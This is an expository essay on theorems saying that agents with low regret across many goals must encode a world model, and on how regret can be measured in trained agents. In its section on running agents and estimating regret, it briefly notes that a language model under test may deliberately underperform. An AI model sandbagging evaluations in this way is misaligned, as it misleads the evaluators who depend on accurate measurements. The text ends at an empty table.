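# Testing whether trained neural agents satisfy robust-competence premises

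## The competence premises and the structure they predict

Several results in the theory of artificial agents show that if an agent performs well enough over a wide enough set of goals or environments, it must carry certain information about its environment. The condition is a *competence premise* and the consequence is a *structural prediction*. In most of these results, the prediction is that the agent has a *world model*, an approximation of the rules by which its environment changes when it acts.

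Researchers have long disputed whether capable agents need a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal copy. A 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby is reputed to prove the opposite, that every good controller of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that it proves much less, since the "model" could be a rule that takes the same action in every state. Their own theorem has a premise precise enough that one can ask whether a trained neural network satisfies it.

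### A two-room example

Consider a robot that moves between a corridor and a storeroom, joined by a stiff door. The robot has two actions, push and walk. Pushing from the corridor puts it in the storeroom with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it in the corridor. Walking from the storeroom always returns it to the corridor. Walking in the corridor and pushing in the storeroom change nothing.

The two rooms are the *states* of this environment. Its *transition function* gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Here it has eight entries. Six are 0 or 1, and the two for pushing in the corridor are uncertain. P is the probability that such a push succeeds.

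A *goal* describes what the robot should bring about, such as "be in the storeroom at the next step" or "be in the storeroom eventually". Richens and colleagues build larger goals by putting sub-goals in a required order and by joining alternatives with "or", where achieving any one alternative is enough. The *goal depth* n is the number of sub-goals in the longest required sequence. For example, "reach the storeroom, then the corridor, then the storeroom again" has depth three. A *goal-conditioned policy* is a rule that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action.

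*Regret*, written δ, is the fraction by which the agent's chance of achieving a goal falls short of the best achievable chance. It ranges from 0 for an optimal agent to 1 for an agent that never achieves the goal. From the corridor, the best chance of being in the storeroom at the next step is 0.5. A robot that pushed nine times in ten and walked otherwise would succeed with probability 0.45, so its regret would be 1 − 0.45/0.5 = 0.1. Because regret is relative, a goal that even the best policy rarely achieves counts as much as an easy one. *Worst-case regret* is the largest regret over all goals in a set, and *average regret* is the mean over goals drawn from a stated distribution.

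### Low regret on every goal

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent's regret is at most δ on every composite goal of depth n or less, and they place no condition on its training or architecture. The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions, and every state must be reachable from every other. Its transition probabilities must stay fixed over time, and the agent must fully observe the current state. The proof also assumes a deterministic policy, one that always returns the same action for the same history and goal.

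The proof is a procedure for working out the transition function from the agent's choices alone. Suppose an observer can see which action the robot takes under any goal, but does not know P. The observer sets a goal that the robot can meet in either of two ways. It can push first and then get through the door *at most k times* in 50 attempts, or walk first and then get through *more than k times* in 50.

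The robot's first action commits it to one of these branches. After that, it only has to keep returning to the corridor and pushing. It can always get back eventually, so whether it succeeds depends only on how many of the 50 pushes work. That number follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 50 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability P. The best achievable chance of success is therefore the binomial probability of k or fewer successful pushes on the "at most" branch, and one minus that probability on the "more than" branch.

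The observer raises k from 0 to 50 and watches the first action. When k is 5, "more than k" is almost certain to succeed, so a low-regret robot has to walk. When k is 45, it has to push. The first action switches somewhere in between, at the median number of successes for an optimal agent. Dividing the value of k at the switch by 50 gives an estimate of P. The procedure needs only the first action, so the observer never runs the 50 attempts.

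If regret can be above zero, the robot's choice of a branch shows the observer only that this branch's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the other's. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the observer's estimate is still correct. At k = 25, the "at most" branch succeeds with probability 0.556 and the "more than" branch with probability 0.444, so choosing the worse one would mean a regret of 0.20, twice what the premise allows. At k = 24, the two probabilities are reversed. The robot must therefore switch at exactly 25, which gives the correct estimate of 25/50.

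The general guarantee is looser. Writing P̂ for the estimate, the theorem of Richens and colleagues is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each attempt uses two sub-goals (get to the corridor and push, then land in the right room), and the committing first action uses one more, so 50 attempts make a goal of depth 101. With P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.5/90), or about 0.07. The bound exceeds the true error because it must hold for every combination of P, n and δ, and because the proof uses a general-purpose tail inequality. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n plus a term of order 1/n.

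Under the formula, greater depth can make up for poor performance. An agent with a regret of 0.9, which achieves goals at a tenth of the best possible rate, has a bound of 0.22 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 10,001. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the door opened only one time in a hundred, the bound at δ = 0.1 and n = 101 would be about 0.015, larger than the probability itself, so an agent could meet the premise without distinguishing a rare event from an impossible one.

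The premise remains severe, because if the agent fails completely on even one goal within the depth limit, δ is 1 and the bound disappears. In the experiment by Richens and colleagues, every agent had a worst-case regret of 1, so the theorem guaranteed nothing, although the procedure still recovered the transition function with a low average error.

The proof uses only the either-or goals described above rather than the full set, and it needs about n of them for each transition. An experimenter would therefore have to check only these *diagnostic goals*. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) narrows the requirement further by stating a premise and a bound for one transition at a time.

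### Why immediate goals are not enough

At n = 1 the bound has a zero in its denominator. Richens and colleagues show that this reflects a fact about agents rather than a weakness of the proof, at least for goals that concern only the next state. Take the goal "be in the storeroom at the next step". The best policy from the corridor is to push, because walking never works. Pushing would be best whether the door opened 1% or 99% of the time. An observer who sees the robot push learns that pushing is no worse than walking, but nothing about the size of P.

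Their proof generalises this. For any set of immediate goals, an optimal agent needs to know only which action is best for each target. If all actions in an environment have identical effects, every choice is optimal, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any value of a given transition probability between 0 and 1. No procedure can extract even a partial bound on that probability from such a policy. An agent with purely immediate goals may still contain a world model, but its competence gives no reason to expect one.

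High scores on tasks that call for one good reaction at a time therefore do not show that a trained agent satisfies the premise, however many such tasks there are. The goals must require the agent to weigh sequences of outcomes against each other.

### Low regret on average

A trained network can't be expected to perform well on every goal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case premise with the premise that regret, averaged uniformly over all transitions and all thresholds k in the diagnostic family, is at most δ̄. It also allows the policy to be stochastic.

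The argument treats each either-or goal as a bet. If one branch succeeds with probability 0.75 and the other with 0.25, then picking the worse one forfeits two thirds of the achievable chance. An agent with low average regret therefore cannot put much probability on the worse branch of clear-cut bets. Bets near 50–50 cost little to get wrong, so they reveal little. The proof separates the two groups with a margin γ between 0 and 0.5, and counts a bet as clear-cut if its chances lie at least γ away from one half. With m attempts per goal, the mean error over all transitions is at most

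2t · (mean of √(P(1 − P)/m)) + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/m,

where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) and t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)). At γ = 0.25, c is 2/3 and t is about 1.73. Setting every P to its least favourable value of 0.5, with δ̄ = 0.1 and 101 attempts, the bound is 0.17 + 0.15, or about 0.32, before the term of order 1/m. The comparison with the figure of 0.07 calls for the same goal depth, though, and depth 101 allows only 50 attempts. The bound is then about 0.39. Other values of γ do not improve it noticeably.

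The weaker premise therefore gives a looser error bound, and the δ̄/c term in that bound does not shrink as goals get longer. Since c is always below 1, the bound never falls below the average regret δ̄, but the worst-case bound goes to zero with increasing depth for any δ below 1.

A mean over transitions can also hide a large error in the one place that matters. Suppose the robot behaves as if the door opened nine times in ten, when the true rate is one in two, and is right about the six certain transitions. It picks the wrong branch for every k from 25 to 44. Its worst-case regret is close to 1, but its average over all eight transitions and 51 thresholds is only about 0.09, because so many of the other goals are easy. It therefore meets Nayebi's premise at δ̄ = 0.1 while being wrong by 0.4 about the door, the only uncertain thing in its world.

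The error bound is also less informative in larger environments. For a given state and action, the probabilities of all next states sum to one, so a "model" that set every probability to zero would have a mean error of one divided by the number of states. That is 0.5 in the two-room building but 0.05 in an environment with 20 states. In the 20-state case, an average regret of 0.1 does not guarantee a model better than this empty one. The average regret would have to fall below 0.05. Any low mean error reported for a recovered model therefore needs to be compared with this baseline.

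### Agents that randomise or cannot see the state

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, keeps the worst-case premise and drops two of the other assumptions, one of which is determinism. An agent that tossed a fair coin between the two branches of every either-or goal would succeed with probability one half whatever the value of P. Since the best achievable chance is at most 1, its regret would never exceed one half, yet an observer could learn nothing about P from its choices. The extension to stochastic policies therefore requires δ below 0.5. The observer looks for the value of k at which the more probable first action changes. The error bound again shrinks as 1/√m in the number of attempts, but with larger constants, and is about 0.12 for the door example.

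| Result | Competence premise | Policies | Guarantee at depth 101, regret 0.1, P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | Worst-case regret | Deterministic | 0.07 for each transition |
| Cifuentes | Worst-case regret, below 0.5 | Stochastic | 0.12 for each transition |
| Nayebi | Average regret | Stochastic | 0.39 on average over transitions, plus a term of order 1/m |

The other assumption is that the agent sees the current state. Cifuentes proves that the result holds without it. Surprisingly, even a robot with no sensors, unable to tell the corridor from the storeroom, would have to encode P to have low regret. This is because moving at random after the first action is an optimal way to pursue the diagnostic goals. A blind robot eventually pushes while it is in the corridor, and each such push succeeds with probability P. Only the first action, a choice between branches, requires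 knowledge, and the robot can make that choice by a calculation using P.

The result holds only because the goals refer to the true state, so the robot can achieve them without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred instead to what the robot observes, and every state looked the same, an optimal agent would need to know nothing about the transition function. Cifuentes also notes that random wandering is optimal only because the goals have no time limit, and that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. Trained systems usually observe only part of their surroundings and have limited time, so it would be a stretch to read the theorem as covering them.

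Cifuentes also weakens the premise in another way. The goal "at most k successes in 50 attempts" is a very long list of alternatives, one for each order in which the successes could fall. Goals with two alternatives are enough, such as "succeed r times in a row, or fail s times in a row". An optimal agent's choice shows whether P to the power r is larger than (1 − P) to the power s, and a range of such comparisons determines P with an error of order (log m)/m. For deterministic policies, the result also holds when regret is below 0.5. These goals are far simpler to state, but the chance of achieving them falls exponentially with their length, so measuring regret on them by experiment takes many trials.

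### Changes of environment

All of the premises so far vary the goal and hold the environment fixed. An earlier theorem does the opposite. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent with one fixed objective that must perform well after changes to its environment. The changes are *local interventions*, each of which alters one variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value or shifting it by a constant. The agent is told which change has taken place but gets no chance to retrain. If its regret is low under all such changes and all random mixtures of them, its policies determine an approximate causal model of the environment: which variables influence which, and how strongly. For small regret the error in that model grows in proportion to the regret. (Regret here is the plain difference in expected payoff from the optimal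 policy.)

In the proof, the observer varies the mixture of two interventions until the agent's decision flips, and the flipping point determines a quantity in the causal model. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have all had a treatment with side effects. To keep making good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

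The theorem covers only decisions that do not themselves affect the environment variables on which the payoff depends, such as classification and diagnosis. It excludes the robot, whose pushes change which room it is in, and most agents that act over many steps. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, but their proof does not cover them. Where the theorem applies, it supports a stronger conclusion than varied goals alone can. Richens and colleagues observe that an agent can be optimal for every goal in a fixed environment without encoding which of two state features causes the other, because the transition function is usually compatible with both directions.

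### The agent structure conjecture

The theorems concern information about the environment, while a looser idea, associated with the researchers John Wentworth and Alex Altair, concerns the agent's internal organisation. The idea is that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), calls this a "pre-formal conjecture" in *Agent structure problem*. Scott Garrabrant posed the question in a short post in 2019, and it became better known when Wentworth described a version of it and offered a bounty for progress.

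Agent-like behaviour here means reliably steering the environment towards a narrow set of outcomes across a wide range of circumstances. Agent-like structure means roughly three parts: a world model that updates with observations, a planning process that uses the model to compare possible actions, and some representation of which outcomes the system favours. The conjecture is "pre-formal" because neither definition is exact.

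The conjecture is qualified with "probably" because an enormous lookup table, listing the right action for every possible history, could behave identically to any well-behaved agent without doing any planning. Defenders of the conjecture reply that such a table grows exponentially with the length of the history, so limiting the system's size, or requiring it to cope with circumstances outside the table, would rule it out. An objection that is harder to dismiss is that a designer could interleave revising plans with revising beliefs so thoroughly that no separate world model ever sits in memory, and the resulting system might perform just as well given more computation. Whether efficient systems tend to keep the two processes apart is an open and partly empirical question.

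### Information in the policy, in the activations and in use

Discussions of world models in neural networks often run together three different claims:

- **Encoding.** The agent's policy determines the transition function to within some error, so that an observer with enough queries could compute it.
- **Readability.** A simple classifier, called a *probe*, can read the relevant feature from the network's *activations*, the numbers its units produce while it processes an input.
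- **Use.** The network relies on that feature when it chooses. The usual test is an *intervention*, in which a researcher alters the activations and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted.

The theorems establish only encoding. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that their result shows that a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. A table of the robot's first actions for k = 0 to 50 illustrates the difference. An observer can compute P from where the entries switch, but no single entry contains P, and a robot that merely looked up its action in the table would not be using an estimate of P.

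Richens and colleagues argue that the activations of any sufficiently capable agent must contain a world model, because the policy is a function of those activations. This is right if the activations are taken across all the diagnostic goals together. But a simple probe may not find the transition function in the activations for any single goal, which is where experimenters usually look for it.

A probe may also detect information that the network's later layers ignore. Researchers have to choose in advance which feature to train the probe on, and a powerful enough probe may work out the answer itself, which leaves it unclear whether the model is in the network or in the probe. Many probing studies also look only for a representation of the current state, such as the position on a game board, while the theorems predict that the probabilities linking one state to the next are represented too.

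Interventions come closest to showing that an agent uses its representation of the world. Richens and colleagues object to them too, because demanding that an agent respond sensibly whenever someone alters that representation is close to assuming that it already has a causal model, which could make the test circular. This objection seems strongest when an experimenter takes success under all interventions for granted. An experiment still provides evidence if the experimenter made a specific prediction in advance and the prediction could have failed.

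### Four possible outcomes

A study of a trained agent can test whether the competence premise holds and whether the predicted structure is present, which gives four possible combinations of results.

| | Researchers find the structure | Researchers search and do not find it |
|---|---|---|
| **Premise holds** | The theorem and the conjecture both fit the case. | If the transition function is not recoverable from the policy, some assumption or measurement is wrong. If a probe or an intervention fails, the theorem is unaffected and the conjecture loses support. |
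| **Premise fails** | The theorem does not apply. The structure has arisen without the competence that would have guaranteed it. | The theorem does not apply. The case fits the conjecture but tests it only weakly. |

An experiment can show that a theorem doesn't apply to a system, but it can't refute a theorem with a correct proof. Suppose a team measured low regret on all the diagnostic goals, applied the recovery procedure and got badly wrong transition probabilities. Some assumption of the theorem must then have failed in the experiment. The environment might contain a hidden variable or drift over time, or the team might have tested too few goals and missed the ones on which the agent fails. If the theorem turned out not to apply to most trained systems, it would still be correct, but we could learn little about those systems from it.

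The theorems give conditions under which a world model must exist but leave open whether one can exist without them, so cases in which the premise fails and the structure is present are not counterexamples either. Richens and colleagues mention one such possibility, an agent that learns its environment's dynamics well but plans badly, so that its regret is high. Recovering the dynamics from its choices might then fail while a probe succeeded. Many such cases would still suggest that something other than broad competence, perhaps the training data or the architecture, accounts for the structure.

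Unlike the theorems, the looser conjecture can be weakened by evidence. It claims that robustly competent systems probably have agent-like internals, so a robustly competent system without them would count against it. How much depends on the thoroughness of the search, since a failed probe may only mean that the researchers trained it on the wrong feature or the wrong layer. The conjecture is also vague enough that a defender can always reply that the system was not robust enough or that the structure took an unfamiliar form. A fair test therefore has to specify the range of circumstances and the kind of structure before anyone looks inside the network.

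## How competence can be measured in a trained agent

Checking a competence premise in a trained agent takes five steps: choose the goals, run the agent on them, find the best achievable chance of success, estimate the regret, and generalise from the tested goals to the rest. All five are manageable in a small simulated environment whose dynamics the experimenter knows. Outside such environments, finding the best achievable chance of success is usually the hardest step.

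### Choosing the goals

Nobody can test an agent on every goal of a given depth. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 state-action pairs, and any subset of these pairs can be the target of a sub-goal, so there are about 10³⁰ possible sub-goals. Cifuentes notes that the number of composite goals grows doubly exponentially with depth.

The diagnostic goals are a much smaller set, with one goal for each transition and threshold k. With 50 attempts per goal, k runs from 0 to 50, so there are 20 × 5 × 20 × 51 = 102,000 goals. The count rises with the square of the number of states, so an environment with 1,000 states and 5 actions would need 255 million.

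Average regret also depends on how often each kind of goal appears. In the 20-state environment that Richens and colleagues used, each state-action pair has at most five possible next states. If each pair has exactly five, all equally likely, then 1,500 of the 2,000 transitions never happen, so the "at most k" branch always succeeds for them. A policy that chose "at most" for every goal and then acted at random would have no regret on three quarters of the goals. Its average regret over all 102,000 goals would be only about 0.04, even though it ignores the environment's dynamics. Over the 500 transitions that can happen, its average regret would be 0.16, and its worst-case regret would be close to 1. An average therefore means little unless the experimenter also reports a constant policy's score on the same goals.

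The averages in the literature are weighted differently. Nayebi's premise weights all transitions and thresholds equally. Richens and colleagues average over the goals that their recovery procedure queried, and the procedure stops querying a transition once the agent's choice switches. An average of 0.04 under one scheme is therefore not comparable with 0.04 under the other.

### Running the agent and estimating regret

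An episode is one attempt at one goal. Estimating a success rate near 0.5 to within 0.025, with 95% confidence, takes 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.025², or about 1,540 episodes. Regret is measured relative to the best achievable chance of success, so where that chance is also near 0.5, an error of 0.025 in the success rate becomes an error of about 0.05 in regret.

Testing 102,000 goals takes about 157 million episodes. If the agent needs ten steps on average to get back to the right state, an episode lasts about 500 steps and the whole test takes about 78 billion. A simulator running a million steps a second would finish in a day. A physical robot taking one step a second would need about 2,500 years.

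The binomial formula gives the best achievable chance of success for these goals. Richens and colleagues prove this by giving the agent an imaginary extra action that returns it directly to the state where the next attempt starts. An extra action can't lower the best achievable chance, so the best chance with it is an upper limit. They then show that an ordinary policy reaches that limit.

The formula implies that if a deterministic agent's first action commits it to the worse of two branches, its regret is at least one minus the worse branch's chance of success divided by the better branch's. Checking the agent's first action once for each goal can therefore reveal a bad choice before running any episodes. Episodes are still necessary to check that the agent carries out the branch it chose.

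Richens and colleagues also suggest a binary search over k, which cuts the queries per transition from 51 to about six. This works for recovering a world model if the agent's choice switches only once, but not for measuring competence, because the search skips most of the goals and an erratic agent could fail on any of them.

Practical problems can make an agent's regret look larger than it is. The diagnostic goals have no deadline, but every experiment does, and an agent that runs out of time counts as having failed. The agent may also be unable to process a goal such as "at most 12 successes in 50", or, if it is a language model, may underperform deliberately.

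### What a random sample can establish

Measuring average regret takes far fewer episodes than measuring regret on each goal. The experimenter draws a goal at random, runs one episode, divides the result (1 or 0) by the best achievable chance of success for that goal, and repeats. The best chance on an either-or goal is at least one half, so the variance of each ratio is at most 1. About 38,000 episodes are then enough to estimate average regret to within 0.01, while the goal-by-goal test needs 157 million.

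A sample without failures also bounds the agent's failure rate, where a failure means picking the worse branch of a clear-cut bet. If the agent fails on a fraction p of all goals, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent draws is (1 − p)^N. This equals 0.05 when p is about 3/N, so after N trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. For 1,000 trials, the bound is 0.3%. The bound applies only to goals drawn from the same distribution, and only if nobody tuned the agent on the sampled goals.

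A failure rate of 0.3% would mean that about 300 of the 102,000 goals fail. Since regret never exceeds 1, those failures can add at most 0.003 to average regret, and a premise about the average would easily still hold. But any one of them can raise worst-case regret to 1. If exactly one goal failed, the experimenter would have to test 96,900 randomly chosen goals to have a 95% chance of finding it, which is almost as many tests as checking every goal.

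Testing every goal still leaves some doubt, because if each goal has its own 95% confidence interval, about 5,100 of the 102,000 intervals would miss the true value. For all the intervals to hold at once with 95% confidence, the test would need about 10,000 episodes per goal, or about a billion in total.

### Searching for failures

An experimenter who suspects that a worst-case premise is false can search directly for goals on which the agent fails. If the agent's regret on one goal is reliably measured at 0.8, its worst-case regret is at least 0.8. If the search finds nothing, the premise may be true or the search may have been too weak. The attacks that defeated superhuman Go programs exposed weaknesses that had rarely appeared in ordinary play.

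Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) describe a relatively simple search in *No Regrets*. They generate 10,000 random solvable levels (configurations of an environment) and run the agent ten times on each. They then rerun the agent on the few percent of levels where it did worst and report the average success rate from the new runs.

The second round matters because some levels look bad by chance. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of solving each level on any run. If it ran ten times on each of 10,000 levels, its success rate on the worst 1% would be about 58%. In fresh runs on those levels, its success rate would be about 90%.

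On a simulated robot navigation task, the training methods that Rutherford and colleagues compared had similar average success over all levels but differed on the levels where each did worst. Measuring only the average would not have revealed this difference. The protocol still tests only a sample of levels, so it may include none of a type that makes up fewer than about 3 in 10,000.

A more aggressive search trains a second system to design levels on which the agent does badly. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) points out that a system rewarded simply for low scores learns to build impossible levels, such as mazes whose exits are walled off. The agent's regret, the gap between the achievable score and its own, is zero on these levels because nobody can succeed on them. To search for high regret instead, the designer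 needs an estimate of the achievable score.

### When the best achievable score is unknown

If the environment is finite and its dynamics are known, a planning algorithm can compute the optimum exactly. In a deterministic puzzle, showing that a solution exists is enough, because the best achievable chance of success is then 1. Rutherford and colleagues use this approach when they score solvable levels by one minus the agent's success rate.

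A planner that sees the whole map is an unfair standard for an agent that doesn't. If the exit is behind one of two doors, with no clue which, and the agent has time to try only one, a planner that knows the layout always succeeds, while the best possible agent succeeds half the time. That agent has a regret of 0.5 relative to the planner, which no training could remove.

When no exact planner is available, evaluators usually compare the tested agent with a reference agent trained on the goal in question. The reference can be a specialist trained from scratch or a copy of the tested agent fine-tuned on that one goal. Training a specialist takes a lot of compute. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this criticism of FARR, which trains a new policy for every environment setting on which it estimates regret. Fine-tuning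 probably takes less compute, but the copy starts with the original's learned behavior and may fail in the same situations.

No reference agent can beat the optimum, so measuring regret against a weak one gives too small a value. If the best achievable success rate is 0.9 and the tested agent reaches 0.4, its true regret is 0.5, and a reference agent with a success rate below 0.9 gives a lower estimate.

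| Score taken as the best achievable | Apparent regret |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (the highest possible success rate) | 0.60 |
| 0.9 (the true optimum) | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0 |

The agent's true regret is above 0.5, the limit set by Cifuentes's theorem for stochastic policies, but with a reference score of 0.5 it would seem to be well below that limit. The same problem affects any evaluation that scales scores by other trained agents' results, as DeepMind's tests of its XLand agents did.

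It is more honest to report regret as a range. Here the reference agent gives a lower limit of 0.20, and the ceiling of 1.0 gives an upper limit of 0.60. A better reference agent raises the lower limit, and solving an easier version of the problem, as in the proof with the imaginary extra action, can reduce the upper limit.

### Regret estimates from training

*Unsupervised environment design* is a family of training methods that generate levels on which the agent's regret is high. These methods estimate regret millions of times during training, so they need a method that takes less compute than training a new specialist for each level. They define regret as the difference between the best achievable score and the agent's score, which can rank levels differently from the fractional regret used in the theorems. If the best achievable success rate on a level is 0.1 and the agent never succeeds,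 the difference is 0.1 but the fractional regret is 1.

PAIRED, a method from Dennis and colleagues, trains a *protagonist*, the agent of interest, alongside an *antagonist*, the reference agent. A third system designs levels on which the antagonist does well and the protagonist does badly. The difference between their scores estimates the protagonist's regret, and the estimate is exact if the antagonist is optimal. If neither agent can solve a level, the estimate is zero, which is far too low if the level is hard but solvable and correct only if it is impossible. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems* adds that the antagonist can be left without a learning signal, which makes the estimate poor.

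The estimate can also be too high. Dennis and colleagues compare the antagonist's best run with the protagonist's average run. This is sensible in a deterministic environment, where one successful run shows that success is possible, but in a random environment the best run can reflect luck rather than skill. Suppose that no policy can succeed more than half the time, and that both agents reach that limit. The antagonist succeeds at least once in four runs with probability 0.94, so the estimated regret averages 0.44 even though the true regret is zero.

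Dennis and colleagues prove that if success and failure are clearly separated and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then minimising the largest regret selects such a policy. This result applies only if training reaches an equilibrium between the agents and the level designer, and a finite training run provides no proof that it has.

Two later estimates of regret do not use an antagonist. Both use the agent's *value function*, its prediction of how much reward it will get from its current situation. *Positive value loss* averages the amounts by which results exceed these predictions and ignores the cases in which they fall short. *Maximum Monte Carlo*, or MaxMC, subtracts the predicted value from the highest score the agent has achieved on the level. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) introduced both estimates and describes positive value loss as highly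 biased because it depends on the agent's current policy.

These estimates can rank levels in the wrong order, as in an example with two levels. On the first, the agent always succeeds, with a score of 1, but predicts only 0.7. On the second, which is solvable, it always fails and predicts 0.1. The true regrets are 0 and 1 respectively, but without discounting, both methods assign about 0.3 to the first level and zero or less to the second.

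Rutherford and colleagues found signs of this in practice. They took an agent trained with MaxMC and collected 2,500 navigation levels, with its success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. MaxMC scores rose slightly with the agent's success rate, whereas true regret on solvable levels falls as success rises. Positive value loss was very noisy and often gave high scores to levels the agent had already mastered. They suspect poor value prediction is the cause, since the robot sees little of its surroundings. Training worked well when they replaced the estimates with a near-exact regret computed on solvable levels, which suggests that the problem is the estimates rather than the use of regret.

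In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) add that MaxMC needs enough runs for the agent's best score to approach the optimum. They propose an estimate that instead compares the agent's result with the most promising position it reached, judged by its own predictions. If the agent predicted a score of 0.8 from some position and ended with 0, it probably wasted an opportunity. In a deterministic environment with accurate predictions, this estimate is a lower bound on regret.

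However, the predictions can be too optimistic, and an impossible level may then get a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level that the agent has never solved. This is reasonable for choosing training levels, and their agents do better with the new estimate. But the estimate would be a very poor measure of competence, because a solvable level that the agent never solves has the largest possible regret and would be scored as having none.

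### Bets against lotteries

The diagnostic goals refer to the true state of the environment. When an agent sees only part of its surroundings, Nayebi uses questions about future observations instead. A *test* specifies a sequence of actions and a set of outcomes, for example "if you push three times, will the door open at least once?" The agent answers yes or no, the actions run in the environment, and the agent wins if its answer was right. The answer does not affect the environment.

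The earlier argument about clear-cut bets also applies to these *fair bets*. If average regret is 0.05, and one answer has at least a 75% chance of being right in half of the bets, the agent puts at most 15% probability on the wrong answer in those bets. Nayebi also requires that neither answer is almost always correct, so an agent can't succeed by always giving the same answer.

Fair bets don't reveal how likely an agent thinks an outcome is. Suppose a closed box contains a red ball with probability r and otherwise a green one, and that any action opens the box permanently. If r is above one half, the best answer to any yes-or-no question about later observations is the one that would be correct if the ball were red. An agent that believes r is 0.6 would therefore give the same answers to every fair bet as one that believes r is 0.9. Nayebi's proof uses a four-state environment of this kind.

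*Threshold bets* remove the ambiguity. The agent chooses between betting on the outcome and entering a lottery with a known chance λ of winning. For example, the experimenter might offer ten lotteries in turn, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If the outcome has probability 0.62, an optimal agent bets on it over the six lotteries with chances up to 0.55 and enters the other four. The experimenter estimates the probability as 0.6, the fraction of choices in which the agent bet on the outcome, and can get a finer estimate by using more lotteries.

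For K lotteries and an average regret of δ̄, Nayebi proves that the mean squared error of these estimates is at most

2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical (root-mean-square) error is at most 0.05. This bound rises to 0.15 at an average regret of 0.01, and to 0.45 at 0.1, which is hardly better than no information. The bound is loose because mistakes near the true odds add little regret. An agent that treated the probability of 0.62 as 0.72 would choose wrongly against only one of the ten lotteries, and its average regret would be less than 0.005.

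Nayebi suggests that the method could suit advanced agents in open-ended settings, because an experimenter can apply it to any history and any test. Collecting the agent's choices is easy, but checking that its regret is low is harder. The best achievable chance of winning a threshold bet is the larger of λ and the true probability of the outcome given the history so far. In an open-ended setting, that history occurs once and the experimenter sees one outcome. The optimum is again unknown, and this time nobody can rerun the situation to estimate it.

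### The circularity objection

Threshold bets closely resemble standard methods for eliciting a forecaster's probabilities, as Nayebi acknowledges, so one could object that the bets test prediction directly. In the partially observed setting, the agent only answers and takes no actions, while the environment carries out a prescribed sequence. If an agent passes such a test, concluding that it can predict its environment seems to restate the result. A similar objection applies to the diagnostic goals, since only the first choice between branches requires any knowledge of the environment.

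Nayebi replies that separating the bet from the action loses nothing, because any agent can commit internally to one of two plans before it acts. The theorem also shows how precisely a set of imperfect yes-or-no choices determines a probability. But neither point explains why an agent that is good at ordinary tasks should be good at these bets.

The objection is strongest when an experimenter measures competence on the bets themselves. In a known environment, the same 102,000 choices yield both the agent's regret from choosing the wrong branch and the recovered transition probabilities. The experimenter can calculate the error in those probabilities by comparing them with the true ones, so a theorem that bounds this error using the measured regret adds nothing. The bound will usually be larger than the error itself.

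The objection has less force when comparing odds is part of a task that somebody wants done. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can repair a machine itself or go and find an engineer. Choosing well requires weighing the chance that the repair works against the chance of finding help. If the robot chose well across many machines and staffing levels, its actions would in effect be threshold bets, and we would learn something new by inferring from them that it has a model of its environment.

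The inference is therefore most informative when the evidence of competence comes from tasks that nobody designed as bets. The theorems don't establish whether good performance on such tasks carries over to the diagnostic goals. An experimenter can test this by keeping the bets out of training and measuring regret on each set separately.

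## Agents in small environments whose dynamics are known

Two teams have recovered world models from agents' choices in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and checked the models against the true dynamics. Both teams built their agents to estimate a model from data and plan with it. The experiments can therefore test whether an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices, but they can't show that competence requires a model.

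### Recovering a planner's model

Richens and colleagues generated an environment in which each state-action pair has at most five possible next states. This limit makes navigation nontrivial, because if any action could lead to any state, every deterministic policy would eventually reach every state.

Each agent learned from a record of states and actions produced by a random policy. The records had 11 lengths, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and the researchers trained ten agents at each length. Since there are 100 state-action pairs, the shortest record contains each pair about five times on average and the longest about 100 times.

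The agent estimated the transition probabilities from its record. Given an either-or goal, it used these estimates to work out which branch was more likely to succeed, took the matching first action, and then planned a route to the state where the attempts take place. The recovery procedure had access to the agent's choices but not to its estimates.

The procedure is simpler than the one in the proof but has a weaker guarantee. It uses runs of identical outcomes, like the two-alternative goals of Cifuentes. The observer first offers a choice between one success and one failure, which shows whether the agent treats the transition as more likely than not. If the agent prefers success, the observer offers a choice between r successes in a row and s failures in a row, and raises s until the agent switches to the successes.

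Suppose the agent's estimate is 0.7 and r is 10. The chance of ten successes in a row is then 0.028, while the chance of two failures in a row is 0.09 and of three is 0.027, so the agent switches at s = 3. The observer takes the midpoint between two and three failures, solves P¹⁰ = (1 − P)^2.5, and gets 0.72. If the agent prefers failure at the start, successes and failures swap roles.

These are the mean errors of the recovered probabilities for four of the training lengths:

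| Goal depth | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
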